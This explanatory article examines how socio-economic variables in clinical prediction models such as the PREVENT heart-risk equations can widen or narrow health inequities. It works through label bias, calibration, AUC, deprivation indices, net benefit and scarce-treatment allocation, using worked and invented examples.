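# Socio-economic variables in clinical prediction models: how they can reinforce health inequities, what the law requires, and what to use instead

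## What a clinical prediction model is and how socio-economic status is measured

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of a health outcome. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient has a disease now, while prognostic models estimate the chance that the patient will develop one, or die, within a set time. Obra, Singh and colleagues (*Systematic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*) examined 690 instruments on MDCalc, a website that clinicians consult, and found that the median instrument had five inputs and that age was the most common input. Some models use far more. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) describes a model for acute kidney injury that drew on 620,000 features from the records of 703,782 patients.

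Socio-economic status (SES) is a person's position as measured by income, education, occupation, wealth or insurance. It predicts illness and early death, so some models include it. But SES also helps to determine who sees a doctor, gets a diagnosis and receives treatment, so a model that uses it can carry existing inequities into new decisions. Poorer patients may also be at higher risk than their other measurements suggest, in which case a model without SES can underestimate their risk.

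### One patient and a heart-risk score

The PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association developed in 2023, estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten or thirty years for adults aged 30 to 79 who have never had it. A doctor might use them for a 63-year-old man who does not smoke, has no diabetes and takes no drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol. His other measurements are average for US adults. The doctor enters his age, sex, cholesterol, systolic blood pressure (the upper number), body mass index and an estimate of how well his kidneys filter blood. The doctor also enters whether he smokes, has diabetes, takes blood pressure drugs and takes cholesterol drugs.

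The equations multiply these values by fixed coefficients, add up the results and convert the sum *s* into a probability, *e<sup>s</sup>*/(1 + *e<sup>s</sup>*). A sum of −2.51 gives 7.5%. In *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated that a woman with average values passes 7.5% at about 68 and a man at about 63, so this man's risk is roughly 7.5%.

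The 7.5% figure is a treatment threshold. Suppose the man's diastolic pressure (the lower number, which the equations do not use) is 84. He then has stage 1 hypertension, the mildest grade, for which the American guideline recommends medication at a predicted risk of 7.5% or more. Two years earlier, when his risk was just under 7.5%, the guideline would have recommended three to six months of changes in diet and habits, and drugs only if his pressure stayed high. His doctor might tell him that about 8 in 100 people like him will develop cardiovascular disease within ten years, the wording that the American Heart Association suggests.

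For some patients, the decision to treat doesn't depend on the risk threshold. *Estimate risk of cardiovascular events*, part of the documentation for preventr, an open-source version of the equations, gives the example of a woman of 50 with diabetes, obesity and a systolic blood pressure of 160 despite treatment. Her predicted ten-year risk is 14.7%, but her blood pressure alone would justify medication.

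People choose where to set a threshold, and they can move it. For statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol, the 2026 American guideline uses the risk of heart attack and stroke, not counting heart failure. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the guideline says doctors should start a statin at a ten-year risk of 5% or more, consider one between 3% and 5%, and choose a high-intensity dose from 10%. The guideline made nearly 25 million more US adults eligible for statins than the previous one, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026). One way to judge a choice of threshold is by its net benefit, which weighs correct treatments against unnecessary ones.

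### Two uses of a prediction

In the heart example, a high number leads to an offer of help, as it does in programmes that assign extra nursing support to high-risk patients. Other rules give a scarce treatment to the patients a model expects to do best. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* discusses New York State's 2015 guidelines for rationing ventilators, which rank patients by an organ failure score to maximise the number who survive to leave hospital. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* develops a variant that gives the treatment to those with the highest predicted gain in survival. A very sick patient may have poor prospects but still gain a lot from treatment, so the two criteria can pick different people.

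The same error can have opposite effects, depending on how the prediction is used. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of death for a poor patient whose true risk is 20%. She gets more help than she needs if high-risk patients receive extra nursing, but she gets lower priority for a ventilator if ventilators go first to low-risk patients.

Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, make a different distinction, between non-polar and polar predictions. The man deciding about blood-pressure pills and his doctor both want an accurate number, because an unnecessary drug has its own harms and costs, so the prediction is non-polar. A patient hoping for an organ or a place in a nursing programme wants a favourable rank even if it is inaccurate, so that prediction is polar. Predictions used to direct help to people at high risk can be either kind, because pills are plentiful but nurses are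 scarce. Paulus and Kent argue that disputes over fairness belong to polar predictions, where patients compete, but that biased data can distort both kinds.

### Label, calibration and AUC

A label is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict, and it can differ from the outcome they care about. Suppose 10 of every 100 people develop diabetes in each of two districts, but doctors test more often in the richer district and record 9 of the 10 cases there, compared with 5 in the poorer one. A model trained on recorded diagnoses will predict a risk of 9% in the richer district and 5% in the poorer one, although the true risk is 10% in both. This is label bias, which occurs when the label misses or distorts the true outcome more in one group than in another.

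Paulus and Kent give a real example from cancer. Doctors find more thyroid and breast cancers in affluent communities partly because they look harder there, so a model trained on diagnoses could steer further screening towards people who are already screened often. Follow-up could also introduce bias, because wealthier patients are more likely to receive it. Obra and colleagues found that 177 of their 690 instruments, about a quarter, had an outcome that depended on following patients after the first visit. This count does not measure how much bias resulted.

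Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model predicts a 7% risk for each of 200 people and 14 of them fall ill, it is well calibrated for the group as a whole. Suppose half of them live in a poor district and 10 of the 14 cases occur there. The observed risk is then 10% in the poor district and 4% elsewhere. If treatment is offered from a predicted risk of 7.5%, nobody qualifies, though the people in the poor district should.

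Even if a model is well calibrated in every group, when groups fall ill at different rates it cannot have both the same error rates in each group and the same share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome, unless it predicts perfectly. Paulus and Kent illustrate this with a test that flags 80% of the people who will have the outcome and clears 80% of those who will not. In a group where 20% have the outcome, half of the people flagged go on to have it. In a group where 30% do, the share is about 63%. Adjusting the test to make these shares equal would make the error rates unequal.

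AUC is the chance that a model ranks a person who has the outcome above a person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients who later had heart attacks received estimates of 12% and 5%, and three who stayed well received 8%, 3% and 2%. The model ranks five of the six possible pairs of one patient from each group correctly, so its AUC is 0.83. If the model doubled all its estimates, the AUC would stay at 0.83 but the calibration would be much worse. A high AUC is therefore weak evidence that the right people cross a threshold.

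Developers seldom examine in depth how their models perform across different groups. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. Comparing the AUC across sex or race was fairly common, but none of the papers used a formal measure of fairness such as equal error rates.

### How socio-economic status enters a model

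Socio-economic status can be measured directly from facts about the person, such as household income, years of education, occupation, or whether their insurer is private or public. Medical records hold few of these. *Interrelationship Between Socioeconomic Status, Depression, and Neuropathy in People with Diabetes*, a British study, inferred patients' status from their postcodes because clinical datasets do not routinely include it. In the United States, the usual exception is insurance type, which hospitals need for billing.

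A patient's address is nearly always on file, so developers use it as a proxy for socio-economic status. A proxy is a variable that stands in for another that nobody measured. It can also stand in for an outcome, as when a model uses past spending on a patient as a measure of medical need. To find an area deprivation score, a researcher matches the patient's address to a census area and looks up the score for that area. *The network neuropsychology of neighborhood deprivation in juvenile myoclonic epilepsy* notes that this method also spares families a long and intrusive conversation about money.

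| Score | What goes into it | Area it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Area deprivation index (United States) | 17 census indicators of poverty, education, housing and employment | Census block group; national rank from 0 to 100 |
| Social deprivation index (United States) | Seven census indicators | Several sizes, from census tract to county; PREVENT goes by ZIP code |
| Scottish Index of Multiple Deprivation | Income, employment, education, health, access to services, crime and housing | Small area, found from the postcode |

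In PREVENT the social deprivation index is optional. Its effect is modest at age 50: Krishnan and colleagues found that moving an otherwise average man from the least to the most deprived tenth of areas raised his risk from 2.5% to 3.3%, and a woman's from 1.6% to 2.0%. The same move can still take someone across a threshold. In *Calculate AHA PREVENT Risk (full model)*, an open-source implementation, the deprivation term does not vary with age, so a 63-year-old man whose risk would be 6.5% in one of the least deprived areas would have a risk somewhat above 8% in one of the most deprived, which is over the 7.5% threshold. The code sorts the ten deciles into only three bands and gives everyone from the seventh to the tenth the same deprivation term.

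An area deprivation score does not measure a person's own status. Kimenai and Shah (2024), in *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores*, favour including deprivation in heart-risk scores but still expect a substantial mismatch between an area's status and an individual's. A hospital study of acute kidney injury, *Impact of area socioeconomic deprivation on major adverse renal events*, gives some idea of its size. In that study, 47.2% of patients from the least deprived quarter of areas had non-manual jobs, against 32.0% from the most deprived quarter. A model that inferred status from area would therefore misclassify close to a third of the patients in the poorest areas, and many in the richest. The study scored whole counties, and scores for smaller areas should be more accurate.

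Kimenai and Shah raise two further problems with deprivation scores. A score combines several conditions, and researchers have not established which of them matters most for an individual's heart risk. A resident with a good income in a district with high crime and poor housing gets the same score as a neighbour who has lost a job. Areas also change, so a score becomes outdated unless someone updates both it and the model. Some addresses have no score. The preventr documentation gives the example of a ZIP code in Fajardo, Puerto Rico, for which the software uses the version of the equations without deprivation.

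### Path-dependent and biomedical variables

A disparity is any measured difference between groups. An inequity is a difference in health or care that is avoidable and unfair. People aged 70 have more strokes than people aged 30, but this disparity is not generally considered unfair. If one district has more strokes than another because its residents could not afford blood-pressure drugs, the disparity is an inequity. Statistics alone cannot distinguish an inequity from other disparities, because the judgement depends on why the difference arose.

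Path-dependent variables, such as past visits, admissions, diagnoses and spending, are model inputs whose recorded values depend on the care a patient could get before. Biomedical variables are measurements of the body, such as blood pressure, blood test results or genotype. Two people with the same kidney damage will have similar blood results if a laboratory tests them today, but only the one who saw a doctor last year has "kidney disease" on file. Family history is also path-dependent because, as Obra and colleagues point out, it relies on what earlier doctors told the patient's relatives.

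Data about the care patients receive can be powerful predictors. Chen and colleagues cite a large study of laboratory tests in which features of the care process predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did. A test order is informative because it reflects a clinician's suspicion, so this information is missing for patients who did not see a clinician.

PREVENT contains both kinds of variable. Systolic pressure and cholesterol are biomedical. "Has diabetes" and "takes a statin" are path-dependent, because an undiagnosed diabetic counts as a person without diabetes. The optional blood test for long-term sugar levels, HbA1c, would reduce this error. Biomedical variables still have to be measured, and the calculator returns no estimate when a required value is missing. Krishnan and colleagues note that doctors greatly underuse the urine test for kidney damage, which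 PREVENT accepts as an optional input. Whether such a test is in a patient's record depends a good deal on past access to care, even though its result may not.

Poverty also affects the body. Khan, Coresh and colleagues (2023), in *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease*, describe social conditions as upstream drivers of heart disease, and note that obesity, diabetes and kidney disease fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups. High blood pressure may result from decades of hard work, bad housing and cheap food. It is still a biomedical variable, because the classification depends on how a value is recorded, not on what caused it, and a cuff gives the same reading whether or not the patient has ever been able to afford a doctor.

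## Why socio-economic status predicts medical history

Poverty affects medical history in two ways. Hard or dangerous work, bad housing, cheap food, smoking and stress make poor people ill more often and at a younger age, which tends to lengthen their medical records. Lack of money also keeps them away from doctors, which tends to shorten their records because they miss tests, diagnoses and treatment. A model trained on these records learns only from the net result.

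### How poverty causes illness

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), in *Healthy life expectancy by national area deprivation, England and Wales* (2026), estimated that, at the death rates of 2022 to 2024, a boy born in the most deprived tenth of areas in England would live 73.2 years, compared with 83.6 in the least deprived tenth. The gap for girls was smaller, 78.3 years against 86.4. For males, the gap in years of good health was about twice the gap in life expectancy, at 49.8 years against 69.2. These figures come from death registrations and from surveys in which people rate their own health, so they do not depend on whether a doctor has diagnosed an illness.

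Illness also starts earlier in poor areas. *Small-area deprivation index does not improve the capability of multisource comorbidity score* (Rea, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) looked for 34 conditions in the hospital diagnoses and dispensed drugs of 1,062,221 people aged 50 to 85 in Sicily. The more deprived the area, the younger the age at which half the residents had at least one of the conditions.

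In the United States, the American College of Cardiology's *Neighborhood-Level Disparities in Hypertension* (2024) describes 56,387 patients with a median age of 43. In the most deprived fifth of areas, 50.7% of patients had high blood pressure, compared with 25.5% in the least deprived fifth. About 61% of the patients in the most deprived areas were Black, compared with 7% in the least deprived, so these figures cannot separate the effect of neighbourhood poverty from that of other disadvantages Black Americans face.

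*Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI* (Rosen-Zvi, Kan-Tor and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual explanations for why wealthier people are healthier in later life, including less stress and trauma, less bodily wear from repeated stress, and better access to timely care. Because access to care is one of the explanations, the gap in life expectancy reflects differences in treatment as well as in how often people become ill. For example, untreated high blood pressure can lead to a stroke. Illness can also cause poverty, as when a stroke ends someone's working life.

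### How poverty keeps illness out of the record

A disease is recorded only if the patient passes several steps, and small losses at each step compound. Suppose two districts have 1,000 adults each, and diabetes affects 100 in the richer district and 150 in the poorer one. The following shares of people with diabetes pass each step.

| Step | Richer district | Poorer district | Missing from the record if the patient stops here |
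|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a doctor | 95% | 80% | Everything |
| Has a blood test | 90% | 80% | The result and all that follows from it |
| Gets a diagnosis | 95% | 90% | The diagnosis, even though the result is on file |
| Has the diagnosis entered in the data | 95% | 90% | The diagnosis, even though the patient knows of it |
| Passes all four | 77% | 52% | |

The data would show 77 people with diabetes in the richer district and 78 in the poorer one, so the recorded rates would be almost equal even though the true rate is 50% higher in the poorer district.

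In the United States, many people go without care because they have no insurance. *Health Insurance Coverage* (Briones and Cohen, 2026) reports that 29.8 million people were uninsured between February and June 2026, including 12.6% of adults aged 18 to 64 and 18.4% of adults below the poverty line. *Key Facts about the Uninsured Population* (Tolbert, Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46.2% of uninsured adults had not seen a doctor or other health professional in the past year. Because of cost, 38.6% of uninsured adults had delayed or gone without care or medicine, compared with 17.0% of adults with private insurance. Nearly seven in ten uninsured adults had been without insurance for more than a year, long enough to leave a gap in any record that a model uses.

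Having insurance does not guarantee that a patient can afford care. Steinzor (2026), in *Uninsured Rate Rises to 11.2% as Coverage Erodes Before Medicaid Cuts*, reports a national survey in which 23% of working-age adults had insurance that did not give them affordable access to care. Patients also delay care for reasons that have little to do with fees. In *Associations between social determinants of health and mental health disorders*, which used data from 413,457 Americans, 3.4% had delayed care in the past year because of transport problems.

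Patients who do see a doctor may still go without tests. *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records* lists socio-economic status, access to care and the splitting of a patient's care between several health systems among the reasons why laboratory results are missing. Even body mass index, a biomedical variable that takes only a scale and a measuring tape to obtain, is recorded less often for patients with few visits. In *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, a study of lung cancer patients in one American health system, 49.6% of all patients had a body mass index on file, compared with 8.4% of the 1,767 patients with fewer than ten days of visits.

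Poorer patients do not always have less complete records, however. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* examined 454,612 young adults in a New York health system, about 45% of whom had a laboratory test related to diabetes. Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, covered 23.2% of the patients whose records were sufficient for the analysis and 21.6% of the rest. All the patients had used the health system within three years, so the comparison excludes people who had not.

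The most direct evidence on missing diagnoses comes from *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024), which compared the illnesses that 134,513 people reported with the diagnoses in their medical records. The participants belonged to All of Us, an American research programme that links volunteers' medical records to surveys. For 29 of 37 conditions, the diagnosis was missing more often for participants with poor access to care, meaning they had delayed it or struggled to pay for it. Among people who said they had high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those with poor access and 41% of the others. On average, participants with poor access had 2.0 diagnoses missing and the rest had 1.7.

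These differences are small compared with the amount missing for everyone. Some illnesses may be missing because participants went to clinics outside the programme, and others because participants were mistaken about what they had. More than half the sample reported trouble getting care, so "poor access" here includes many people with fairly mild difficulties. The gap between people who see a doctor regularly and people who hardly ever do could be wider.

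Treatment also creates records, such as prescriptions, follow-up visits and bills. Tolbert and colleagues report that uninsured adults with a chronic illness were three to four times as likely to delay or go without care because of cost as insured adults with the same illness. The American College of Cardiology reports that 61.3% of patients with high blood pressure in the most deprived areas received treatment, compared with 64.5% in the least deprived. That gap is small, but the figures cover only people who were already patients.

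A dataset can omit even a diagnosis that a doctor has made. In *Keep it simple?*, Brilleman, Gravelle and colleagues (2014) found asthma in 14.3% of English patients when they required only a diagnosis, but in 6.5% when they also required a recent inhaler prescription. Under the second definition, a patient who stopped collecting inhalers would no longer count as asthmatic. Chen and colleagues note that in the United States, uninsured Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than privately insured white patients to have a primary care doctor who uses electronic records.

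Researchers often join records from different sources, and poorer people are more likely to be missing from the joined data. *Data Linkage* reviewed eleven studies of how often records could be matched, and nine found lower match rates among people of lower socio-economic status. This was mainly because fewer of them consented to the matching and their data were less complete.

### The Oregon lottery

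Simply comparing insured and uninsured people can mislead, because people in poor health may be more likely to buy insurance, as *The health conditions and the health care consumption of the uninsured* points out. Oregon happened to avoid this problem in 2008, when it drew names from a waiting list to decide which low-income adults could apply for Medicaid. *The Oregon experiment* (2013) compared 6,387 adults whose names were drawn with 5,842 whose names were not, about two years after the lottery. Since everyone on the list had a low income, the lottery separates the effect of insurance from other effects of poverty.

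The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* found that coverage added 2.7 office visits a year to the average of 5.5 without it, raised the chance of a hospital admission by 30%, and doubled the number of mammograms. All of these are path-dependent variables, and they changed because of a lottery that decided who could apply for coverage.

*The Oregon experiment* found that Medicaid coverage raised the probability of a new diabetes diagnosis by 3.8 percentage points, from a base of 1.1%, but found no significant change in average HbA1c or in the share of people with a level of 6.5% or more. New depression diagnoses also rose by 3.8 points, from a base of 4.8%, while the share of people who screened positive for depression fell by about 9 points from 30%. A model that used diagnoses to measure depression would have wrongly rated the insured group as more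 depressed.

Coverage had no significant effect, however, on diagnoses of high blood pressure or high cholesterol. Participants reported their own diagnoses, so the experiment measured what doctors had told them, which may differ from what was in their medical records.

### Free care and paid care

If lack of money shortens patients' medical records, the effect should be weaker where care is free. Patients in England pay nothing to see a family doctor, and about 90% of prescriptions carried no charge in 2007–08. Brilleman and colleagues used data from that year to calculate the cost of consultations, drugs and tests for 86,100 patients at 174 practices, which averaged £330 per patient. Patients in the most deprived tenth of areas cost 1.50 times as much as those in the least deprived tenth. Adjusting for 17 chronic diseases reduced the ratio to 1.19, and adjusting for a finer list of 114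 conditions reduced it to 1.15.

For every £100 that the practices spent on a patient in the least deprived areas, they spent £150 in the most deprived, and recorded illness accounts for about £35 of the extra £50. Brilleman and colleagues read the remaining £15 as a sign that poorer patients receive somewhat more care than equally ill richer ones, but warn that incomplete data on illness would produce the same pattern. The unexplained gap shrank as the list of diseases grew longer, so fuller data, including the severity of each disease, might shrink it further. The study covers only primary care, and access to hospital specialists may follow a different pattern. The English deprivation index also includes a measure of poor health, so some of the link between deprivation and illness comes from how the index is built.

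Barr, Head and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the hidden burden*, looked for undiagnosed illness in English surveys that included blood pressure readings, blood tests and a mental health questionnaire. They estimated that 23% of people with high blood pressure were undiagnosed, and that this share was lower in deprived areas than in affluent ones. For diabetes, the undiagnosed share differed little between areas. Barr and colleagues suggest that poorer people may have more illnesses, so they see doctors more often and have more chances of a diagnosis. If so, illness would lengthen their medical records both directly and through these extra visits.

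Depression was the exception. About 64% of people with signs of it had no diagnosis, and the share was higher in deprived areas. Deprivation can therefore still affect who gets diagnosed with some conditions, even when appointments are free. The questionnaire also picks up distress that is not clinical depression, and with Barr and colleagues' adjustment for this, the undiagnosed share would be nearer 49%. Their results for high blood pressure and diabetes are less certain, because the regional pattern reversed when they used family doctors' records instead of people's own reports to identify who had been diagnosed.

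Evidence from other countries is similar but incomplete. *Undiagnosed diabetes mellitus among older adults*, which covers eleven European countries and Israel, found no significant difference in education between people with diagnosed and undiagnosed diabetes. In the Philippines, where public primary care is free, *Study on health seeking behaviour and determinants of undiagnosed hypertension* found that household wealth did not differ between people with diagnosed and undiagnosed high blood pressure. Earlier studies in Indonesia and Kenya, where patients paid, had found that disposable income helped people get a diagnosis. The Philippine result is weak evidence, though, because all 516 people came from poor households and differed little in wealth.

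American studies have found the opposite pattern. Barr and colleagues cite a study of All of Us participants that found more undiagnosed high blood pressure in deprived neighbourhoods, and they suggest that more equal access to care explains the English result. *Impact of the Affordable Care Act on Access to Care* found that insured Americans had more diagnosed diabetes and used more medicines than uninsured ones in 2011–12.

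The contrast matters for any model that uses spending to measure need. In English primary care, ranking patients by past spending would put poorer patients above richer ones, mostly because they are sicker. In the United States, an uninsured patient can be very ill and cost almost nothing. An algorithm used there to select patients for extra care by predicted cost passed over Black patients who were as ill as the white patients it selected.

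### Why past care carries socio-economic status

A model's predictions can still depend on income, insurance and address after a developer deletes those variables. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are poor, and that 40% of the poor patients and 15% of the others had no visits last year. Of the 275 patients without a visit, 200 are poor, or 73%. A model that lowers its estimate for people with no visits therefore lowers it for a mostly poor group, even though income is not an input. Together, variables such as visits, prescriptions, missed appointments and emergency admissions can indicate a patient's socio-economic status more accurately than any one of them alone. Researchers have also inferred socio-economic status from medical images.

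In the Sicilian study, Rea and colleagues first predicted death within a year from their score of past illnesses, then added the deprivation of each person's area. The AUC was 0.78 both times, and they concluded that past illness absorbed almost all of the effect of deprivation. That conclusion is a little too strong, because among people with the same score, those in the most deprived areas still had a death rate about 15% higher than those in the least deprived. Only 6% of the population lived in the most deprived areas, so a difference of that size hardly affects the ranking of a million people, which is what the AUC measures. Sicily also has universal health cover, so hospital diagnoses and dispensed drugs should follow illness fairly closely. Where patients pay for care, the same variables would reflect both illness and the ability to afford care.

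Missing entries also reflect socio-economic status, since a blood test may be absent either because a doctor saw the patient and had no reason to order it or because the patient never came. Suppose a health system has 750 people with no diabetes test on file. Six hundred see a doctor regularly, and 2% of them have diabetes, because doctors have already tested most of the people they suspected. The other 150 seldom see a doctor, and 10% of them have diabetes. Altogether 27 of the 750 have the disease, so a model that uses only the fact that the test is missing gives all of them a risk of 3.6%. That is nearly twice the true risk of the regular patients and about a third of the true risk of the others.

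A missing test leaves a visible gap in the record, but a missing diagnosis usually does not, because doctors record the diseases that patients have and seldom list the ones they do not have. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* describes the same problem with homelessness. A note that mentions homelessness is good evidence of it, but a note that does not mention it may mean only that the doctor did not ask.

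Zink and colleagues tested how these gaps affect predictions. They trained a model on the records of 52,046 people to predict who would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within two years. Its inputs included past diagnoses, laboratory results, and the numbers of procedures and medicines, but not income or insurance. The model identified 66.4% of new cases among people with good access to care, compared with 58.2% among those who struggled to pay for it and 57.0% among those who had delayed it. The AUC did not differ significantly between the groups, so the difference appeared only once the researchers set a threshold.

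Adding participants' self-reported illnesses raised the share of cases identified to 69.4% among people who struggled to pay, which suggests that missing diagnoses caused much of the shortfall. But the outcome came from the same records, and because of this label bias, the model's true failure rate among people with poor access could be higher than these figures show.

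## When using socio-economic status widens the gap in treatment and when it narrows it

Adding SES to a clinical prediction model can reduce or increase the treatment poorer patients receive. Three invented cases show how. Each has 1,000 richer and 1,000 poorer patients, and the model's only information about each patient is their group. In the two cases in the table, there is enough treatment for everyone, and doctors offer it to any patient whose predicted risk reaches the treatment threshold. In the third case, described below, treatment is scarce.

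| | Under-recorded illness (invented) | Extra risk (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| True risk, richer and poorer group | 20% and 20% | 6% and 12% |
| Risk in the records | 18% and 12% | 6% and 12% |
| Prediction with SES | 18% and 12% | 6% and 12% |
| Prediction without SES | 15% for both | 9% for both |
| Treatment threshold | 14% | 10% |
| Who gets treatment with SES | Richer group only | Poorer group only |
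| Who gets treatment without SES | Both groups | Nobody |

### Under-recorded illness

In the under-recorded case, 200 of the 1,000 people in each group are ill, but doctors have recorded 180 of them in the richer group and only 120 in the poorer one. A model that includes SES therefore underestimates the poorer group's risk and puts all 1,000 of them below the treatment threshold, including the 200 who are ill. A model without SES uses the 300 recorded illnesses to give all 2,000 people the same 15% risk, which is above the threshold, so everyone gets treatment.

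A developer who compared the two models on the records would choose the one with SES, which is the harmful one. It is perfectly calibrated to the records in both groups and has an AUC of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for the model without SES. Against true illness, both models have an AUC of 0.5, because SES is unrelated to true illness here. *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024), which sets out what a panel of 14 experts agreed about race in prediction models, warns that the usual performance measures cannot detect label bias. Detecting it requires outside knowledge of how the data came about.

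Leaving SES out only partly solves the problem. The prediction of 15% is still too low, and with a threshold of 16% nobody would get treatment although 400 people are ill. In practice a model would also have other inputs, such as past visits, from which it could partly reconstruct the two groups. Training the model on true illness would solve the problem, because it would then predict 20% for everyone, with or without SES. Manski (2021), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, quotes similar advice from Obermeyer and colleagues, who study bias in health algorithms. They tell developers to concentrate on the variable that an algorithm predicts, and say that an algorithm with the right target may well benefit from race and ZIP code as inputs.

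*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes a common way in which such labels arise. Developers often define an illness by a test result and count untested patients as healthy, as in many sepsis models. If doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, the data miss more of that group's illness. Chang and colleagues proved that this does not make a model rank one group less accurately than the other if the groups have the same mix of characteristics and the same risk for each characteristic. If the mix differs, undertesting the higher-risk group, usually the poorer patients, can harm the ranking, but undertesting the lower-risk group does not. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that a patient's characteristics determine illness exactly, but simulations supported the result.

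*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. When only a fifth of the labels were changed, models trained without the disadvantaged group's data treated the groups more equally than models trained with it. More data on poorer patients will therefore not help if the new records miss their illnesses as often as the old ones did.

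### Extra risk

In the extra-risk case, the records are accurate and poorer patients are twice as likely to fall ill. A model without SES predicts a 9% risk for everyone, so nobody gets treatment, although the poorer group's actual risk of 12% is above the threshold. Adding SES gets the poorer group treated and doesn't change treatment for the richer group, whose predicted risk is below the threshold with or without it.

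Omitting SES harms one of the two groups whenever the treatment threshold lies between their risks. With a threshold of 8%, for example, a model without SES would lead doctors to treat everyone, including 1,000 richer people for whom the treatment does more harm than good.

In real data, under-recording can cancel out a poorer group's extra risk. In the earlier example of two districts, 100 adults in the richer district and 150 in the poorer one had diabetes, but only 77 and 78 cases were recorded. SES would add almost nothing to a model trained on that data, so a developer might reasonably drop it and never learn that the model underestimates risk in the poorer district by almost half.

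### Net benefit

Net benefit puts the value of a model's decisions into one number. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, derive it from the treatment threshold, *t*. For a patient whose risk is exactly *t*, treating and not treating are equally good. The gain from treating an ill person, multiplied by *t*, must then equal the harm of treating a healthy person, multiplied by 1 − *t*. One unnecessary treatment therefore does *t*/(1 − *t*) times as much harm as one correct treatment does good. If a model leads to TP correct treatments (true positives) and FP unnecessary ones (false positives) among N patients:

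net benefit = (TP − FP × *t*/(1 − *t*)) / N

In the extra-risk case the threshold is 10%, so *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1/9, which means doctors accept nine unnecessary treatments for each correct one. With SES in the model, the 1,000 poorer patients get treatment, and 120 of them need it. The net benefit is (120 − 880/9)/2,000, or 0.011, which is equivalent to 11 correct treatments per 1,000 patients with no unnecessary ones. Without SES nobody gets treatment and the net benefit is zero, while treating everyone would give −0.011.

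Net benefit has a weakness for comparing groups. If nobody gets treatment, it is zero in both groups, even though twice as many people fall ill in the poorer one. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore propose a subgroup net benefit, 1 − *π* + *λ* × net benefit, where *π* is the share of the group with the illness and *λ* is the treatment's effectiveness, from 0 (useless) to 1 (a complete cure). A score of 1 means the illness places no burden on the group.

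Suppose the treatment in the extra-risk case prevents half of all illness, so *λ* is 0.5. When the model leaves out SES, the richer group scores 0.94 and the poorer group 0.88. When the model includes SES, the poorer group's net benefit is 0.022, which raises its score to 0.891 and narrows the gap from 0.060 to 0.049.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied this measure to lung cancer screening, using data on 480,488 volunteers in UK Biobank, a research database. Screening people with a predicted risk of at least 1.5% narrowed the gap between the most and least deprived fifths of areas from 42 to 38 units per 10,000 people, where one unit is the difference between a healthy person and one with untreated cancer. The models performed about equally well with and without deprivation as an input.

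An estimate of net benefit is only as accurate as the label used to calculate it. In the under-recorded case, the net benefit of treating the poorer group, calculated within that group from the records, is −0.023, so withholding treatment looks right. Counting all 200 people who are ill, the true net benefit is +0.070.

### Scarce treatment

In the third invented case, there are 1,000 organs for the 2,000 patients. With a transplant, 85% of richer patients and 75% of poorer patients survive. Without one, 60% of richer patients and 50% of poorer patients survive.

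| Who gets the 1,000 organs | Richer survivors | Poorer survivors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |
| Patients with the best predicted survival (all richer) | 850 | 500 | 1,350 |
| Poorer patients only | 600 | 750 | 1,350 |
| Half of each group, by lottery | 725 | 625 | 1,350 |

A hospital that ranks patients by predicted survival after a transplant will put every richer patient ahead of every poorer one. This ranking saves no more lives than a lottery, because a transplant raises the chance of survival by 25 percentage points in both groups. The ranking also widens the survival gap between the groups from 10 points to 35.

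The ranking confuses prognosis (how well a patient will do) with benefit (how much difference the treatment makes). *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the end-stage cancer patients it expects to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital treats the patients who would benefit less.

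Ranking by benefit would produce a tie in the transplant case, which the hospital could break with a lottery or by waiting time. SES could then stay in the model without disadvantaging anyone. But benefit can differ between groups. If poorer patients could not afford anti-rejection drugs and only 65% survived with a transplant, their benefit would be 15 points, and giving every organ to the richer group would save 100 more lives than giving them all to the poorer group. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, points out that when groups respond differently to a treatment, equal treatment rates and equal outcomes cannot both be achieved. Changing the model's variables would not remove that conflict, but paying for poorer patients' drugs would.

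### How untreated patients become training data

Developers retrain models on new records that earlier predictions have already affected. In the under-recorded case, doctors might order fewer tests for poorer patients because the model predicts a low risk for them. If the recorded share of the poorer group's illness then fell from 60% to 40%, the next model would predict a risk of 8% for them instead of 12%. Chang and colleagues describe the same loop, in which missing tests lead to low predictions, which lead to fewer tests.

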